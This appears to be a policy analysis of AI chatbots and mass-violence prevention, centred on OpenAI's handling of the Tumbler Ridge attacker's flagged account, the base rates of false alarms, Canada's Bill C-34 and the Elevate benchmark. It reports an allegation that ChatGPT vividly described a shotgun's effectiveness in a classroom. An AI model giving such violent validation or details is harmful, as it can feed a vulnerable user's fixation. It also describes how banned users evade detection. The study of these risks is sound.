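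An agent run by a company with good classifiers would still refuse to do the work, however patient it was. A capable agent built on an open model is more worrying, because no company reads the requests. Its user would need the computing power to run it and would still have to do the physical work himself, which very few novices could complete in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. Open models should have roughly caught up with the models in that trial by now, so the help now freely available is of a kind that has not been shown to make much difference.

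If open models continue to trail closed models by six months to a year, they will match the closed models of November 2026 between May and November 2027. The filters that companies now put on those closed models would then protect much less. Checks on materials would matter more, because a DNA supplier can refuse an order without knowing which AI the customer used.

The American policy on DNA screening takes full effect in October 2027, near the end of that period, and applies only to buyers with federal funding. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to other buyers. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law covering every supplier, pass it early in the term that begins in January 2027, and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that hopeful schedule, private buyers might not face mandatory screening until early 2028.

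## Can they be noticed before they act?

Many of them can be noticed, because about half of American mass shooters revealed their plans to somebody beforehand. It is harder to tell them apart from the far larger number of people who say similar things and never hurt anyone. AI companies now see some of these disclosures before anybody else does. In the best-documented case, OpenAI staff noticed a future attacker eight months before the attack and did not call the police.

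### How often attackers tell someone

Leakage occurs when an attacker reveals their intent before the attack, whether to other people, online or to a chatbot. The FBI's 2018 study of 63 active shooters in the United States between 2000 and 2013 found leakage in 56 per cent of cases. Seven of the eight attackers under 18 had leaked, compared with about half of the adults. The 2021 study by Peterson and colleagues, using the Violence Project's data, found that slightly under half of 170 public mass shooters had leaked their intent.

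The true share of would-be attackers who reveal their intent beforehand is probably higher than studies of attackers find, because those studies leave out people who were arrested after talking about a plan, and investigators can't count remarks that nobody reported. The studies also leave out people who made the same remarks and did nothing, so they can't show how many there are.

Peterson and colleagues found that leakage was linked to suicidality and earlier counselling, and interpreted it as a cry for help more than a bid for attention. Fame-seekers may still leak more often than other attackers, since they want an audience. Only 12 of the 170 attackers in the study counted as fame-seekers, too few to rule out a moderate difference. However, a fame-seeker who fears an early arrest has a reason to wait, and a post made minutes before the shooting counts as leakage but gives nobody time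 to act.

People who hear about a plan often keep it to themselves. In the FBI study, someone had reported the attacker's worrying behaviour to the police in 41 per cent of cases. More often, people raised it with the attacker directly, or did nothing.

Anyone can report a public post, but usually only the AI company can see a conversation with a chatbot, according to Mother Jones, an American magazine that interviewed five leaders in threat assessment. The man accused of the 2025 Florida State University shooting had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court. He was still asking it about his gun three minutes before the shooting. The earlier messages were worrying mainly in combination, since a criminology student might ask the same question about courts.

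### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two relatives at home. She then killed five children and an educator at her former secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account several times the previous June, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). According to one of the lawsuits that followed, the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), later told the Canadian government that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral.

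How OpenAI reached that decision is in dispute. The company has confirmed that staff debated a referral. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits that thirty people who were at the school filed in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

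The conversations would help settle whether the reviewers made a reasonable mistake. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) repeats a claim by Mother Jones that ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If the reviewers read that exchange, it is hard to see why they thought the danger too slight to report. But the attacker opened a second account after the ban, so the reviewers may never have seen the exchange.

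OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and it first contacted the RCMP two days after the attack.

Closing an account without telling anyone may be the worst option. It stops the company from helping a user it has just judged to be worrying, but also from seeing what that user does next. One threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people often get round a ban and carry on. A Canadian law enforcement source thought OpenAI had been trying to limit its own risk.

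It is much less clear that a call from OpenAI would have prevented the attack, because the police already knew the attacker. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they took guns from the house and later returned them, though she used different guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized against her will and had dropped out of school. A report from OpenAI would have given the police recent evidence of violent thoughts, and they might or might not have acted on it.

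### What OpenAI and governments changed

OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for referrals some months before O'Leary wrote to the government in late February. A user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time for the company to consider a case serious. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. According to QOSHE's *OpenAI's safety pledges in the wake of Tumbler Ridge aren't AI regulation* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed to a review of accounts OpenAI had already flagged. He later apologised to the town.

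OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current procedure. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The most serious cases go to a deeper investigation, and mental health experts advise on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The word "imminent" is still a problem. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the flag, which is not imminent in the ordinary sense, and some school attackers plan for as long. O'Leary's assurance therefore depends on staff reading the word broadly, and a future manager could read it more narrowly without changing the rule.

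OpenAI's procedure also leaves gaps. It covers only one company, and specialists told Mother Jones that urgent cases have involved other chatbots, which they would not name. OpenAI's contracts with businesses that buy ChatGPT for their staff largely keep it from looking at what more than nine million users type. Nobody monitors a model that someone runs on their own computer.

No law in Canada or the United States seems to impose a general duty on AI companies to report a user who is planning violence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but a private chat with an AI model may not count as hosted content. California legislators considered a bill on "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. According to the California State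 Assembly analysis, the bill dealt with how a companion chatbot should respond to the user.

Canada's main response, Bill C-34, would require a chatbot service to end the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, puts the maximum penalty at $10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. British Columbia had asked for companies to be required to tell the police, but the bill does not require this, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). A new regulator would instead issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

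The bill was still in committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expects amendments in the new year. British Columbia had already sued OpenAI in California in September, seeking money to cover the costs of the attack and a court order changing how the company handles such conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging the order, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports.

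### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate system will mostly flag people who aren't dangerous, because so few people are planning attacks. OpenAI has more than a billion users, according to Kwon's statement in MobileSyrup (2026). Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning an attack, and in a year software flags 90 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 people who are planning attacks and about a million who aren't, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

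A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent of users is also much harder to achieve than it sounds. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion queries a day, or over 900 billion a year. To keep false flags to a million a year, the software could wrongly flag no more than one query in 900,000.

Further checks can greatly improve the odds. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose human reviewers escalate 90 per cent of the real planners they see and 1 per cent of the others. The company then waits for a second flag in a later conversation, which comes from 80 per cent of the remaining planners and 5 per cent of the remaining others.

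| Stage | Planners left | Other people left | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the user | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| A reviewer agrees | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| A later conversation is flagged | 648 | 500 | 56% |

The reviewers' workload is manageable. Reviewing a million cases at ten minutes each would take about 170,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 95 full-time employees.

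The gain from waiting for a second flag is less certain. A crime novelist whose first chapter triggers a flag will probably trigger another with the second chapter, so false alarms repeat more often than assumed in the table. Waiting is also dangerous if the first flag comes the day before an attack. And if a banned user opens a new account, the company won't count a flag there as the second unless it recognises the user.

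A company can also narrow the trigger, for example by requiring a named place and a date. This would spare most novelists and angry teenagers, but it would miss attackers who don't mention those details. OpenAI did the opposite when it stopped requiring a target, a weapon and a time, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer attackers.

The assumption of 1,000 planners is probably far too high for attackers without a cause, because the true crime community produces around ten visible attacks or plots a year. With 50 planners, the same three stages would leave 32 planners among 500 other people, so about 6 per cent of those left would be planners. But the system would also catch people planning other kinds of violence. One specialist told Mother Jones about half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots, most of which concerned workplace violence. Some of the false alarms would involve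 suicidal people who need help, though not necessarily from the police.

### What monitoring costs everyone else

In the example, if OpenAI called the police whenever a reviewer was worried, officers would visit 10,000 people a year who were planning nothing. Some of them would be mentally ill or suicidal, and a visit from armed police could frighten them or go badly wrong. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police have often mishandled the warnings they did get. He still thinks companies should be liable when their products encourage harm.

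The loss of privacy starts earlier, when an employee reads a million people's conversations to find 900. Many of those people will have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else. If they learn that a stranger may read what they write, some will stop confiding in it, including people with no other outlet. Would-be attackers may also stop, or switch to a model that nobody monitors, and the warning would be lost. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

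The companies' incentives have also changed. Before Tumbler Ridge, a company risked a privacy scandal if it reported a harmless customer, and seldom faced consequences if it stayed silent. Now a missed attacker can bring dozens of lawsuits, while a needless police visit does the company little harm. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, a commentary on the bill, argues that vague duties and large fines will push companies to be too cautious. The advocacy group that reposted it opposes the bill, but the argument about incentives is sound. The government replies that the bill would not require services to monitor proactively for all harmful content, but a chatbot can't break off a conversation about killing someone unless software is checking what users type.

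A narrow legal duty might be the best compromise. An article from The Conversation proposes a duty to warn that applies only after an AI system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case, starting with the most serious threats. Such a duty would give companies a reason to report the clearest cases without making them liable for every angry message. It would not by itself have settled the Tumbler Ridge case, because the reviewers there disagreed about how serious the threat was.

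Publishing the number of referrals and their outcomes would also help. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation that the company made in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and it is usually illegal in itself. Reports about violence will never be as reliable, because a violent message is usually legal and its importance depends on what the writer intends to do.

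### Who acts on a warning?

A threat assessment team brings together people trained in mental health and law enforcement. They collect what a person's family, school, employer and local police know about him, whereas an AI company knows only what the user typed. The team then judges how dangerous he is and decides what to do, which may mean treatment, removing weapons or an arrest.

Extra information about a user can greatly change the estimated risk. After human review in the example, 7.5 per cent of flagged users were real planners. Suppose the team learns that the police once took guns from a user's home, and that this is 20 times as common among planners as among other flagged users. The chance that this user is planning an attack rises to about 62 per cent. The factor of 20 is invented, but in Tumbler Ridge the police had a record of this kind and OpenAI had the conversations, and nobody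 combined them.

Canadian officials have discussed letting outside experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. A commentary in The Tyee (2026) calls for an independent body, answerable to public law, whose staff can distinguish violent thoughts from an intention to act. Such a body would take the decision away from company employees, who may be thinking about their employer's reputation. It could also close harmless cases without involving the police. But it would hold very sensitive records and need strict rules on how long to keep them.

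Better detection would achieve little if nobody took responsibility for acting on it. The Southport attacker's school, the police and Prevent all knew about him years before the attack, but the inquiry found that no agency had taken responsibility for the risk he posed. A warning from an AI company could easily have become another referral that an agency closed. Britain also did not yet have the proposed offence of planning a mass killing without an ideological motive.

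Researchers can't easily show that threat assessment prevents attacks, because attacks are rare and nobody knows which of the people a team helped would otherwise have killed. The best reason to fund it is that it also helps people who are suicidal, abused or frightened, so most of the work is useful even if a team rarely meets a future killer.

### How a chatbot should answer someone with a grievance

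If leakage is often a cry for help, it matters how a chatbot responds to it. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that chatbots can produce "facilitated fixation", in which a vulnerable person looking for validation gets it along with practical information. Another specialist had seen chatbots' technical answers make insecure people feel powerful. These are clinicians' impressions of confidential cases, so outsiders can't check them. The pattern may also arise because people who were already fixated use chatbots more.

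The Christchurch Call Foundation's new Elevate benchmark tests how models respond to such people. Mackenzie Rice, who works on it, explained the design in an interview (Jankowicz 2026, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*). The foundation tested 11 chatbots in two kinds of conversation. In one, the simulated user looks for information, and the model should recognise when to refuse or give only part of an answer. In the other, the user expresses a grievance, and the model should avoid making it more extreme. A model fails a conversation if most judges think it failed. Rice said the foundation did not require unanimity because people disagreed about where harm begins.

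Most earlier tests asked whether a model would help plan an attack or make a weapon, so a test of how models respond before someone wants to do either is useful. It requires at least that a model not endorse or introduce an extremist ideology. That fits a young man drifting towards neo-Nazism better than one who hates everybody, because a model could avoid every ideology and still agree with a lonely boy that his classmates deserve to suffer. The benchmark also measures only what models write, so it would take a study of real users to show whether better answers make anyone less violent.

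Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to break off the conversation and offer contact with a human, which might work for someone who wants to be stopped. Others may feel rejected again and open another chatbot. For teenagers, OpenAI's parental controls may alert a parent who has linked accounts if reviewers see signs of acute distress. This could suit the true crime community, whose members are mostly of school age, but teenagers can avoid it by using an account their parents don't know about.

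### Does it help to withhold attackers' names?

Withholding attackers' names is meant to remove the reward a fame-seeker expects and to give later attackers fewer models to copy. There is good evidence that attackers copy one another. Many name earlier killers in their writings, and Lankford and Silver found that those influenced by a previous attacker killed more people. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Sherry Towers and colleagues, 2015) estimated that a mass killing with guns in the United States raised the chance of another for about 13 days, and that each led to at least 0.3 more on average. The estimate is based on the timing of attacks, so it can't separate the effect of publishing the killer's name from the effect of reporting the killing at all.

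Research on suicide gives some support for withholding attackers' names. Suicides in the Vienna underground fell by about four-fifths during 1987, after journalists agreed to report them less dramatically. But the journalists changed much more in their coverage than whether they printed names, and a person who wants to die is not necessarily looking for fame.

No study seems to have compared attacks before and after news organisations stopped naming attackers. The effect of withholding names would be hard to test, because anyone can find them online. New Zealand's prime minister refused to name the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, but a gunman in Buffalo, New York, still modelled his 2022 attack on the Christchurch one. Withholding names would have little effect on the true crime community, whose members make and share tributes to their favourite killers. It might do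 more to keep a lonely teenager from discovering those killers.

Between 7 and 15 per cent of American mass shooters wanted fame, so deterring a quarter of them would prevent only about 2 to 4 per cent of attacks. Lankford and Silver found a fame motive in 41 per cent of the shootings that killed eight or more people, so the same rate of deterrence would prevent about a tenth of those.

Leaving out attackers' names also takes little away from news coverage, since reporters can still describe an attacker's history and officials' mistakes. A complete ban on naming attackers would go too far, because people who knew an attacker may come forward once they hear the name, and OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account only after the name was public. Police could give a name privately to the companies that need it, and news organisations could print it once and then leave it out.
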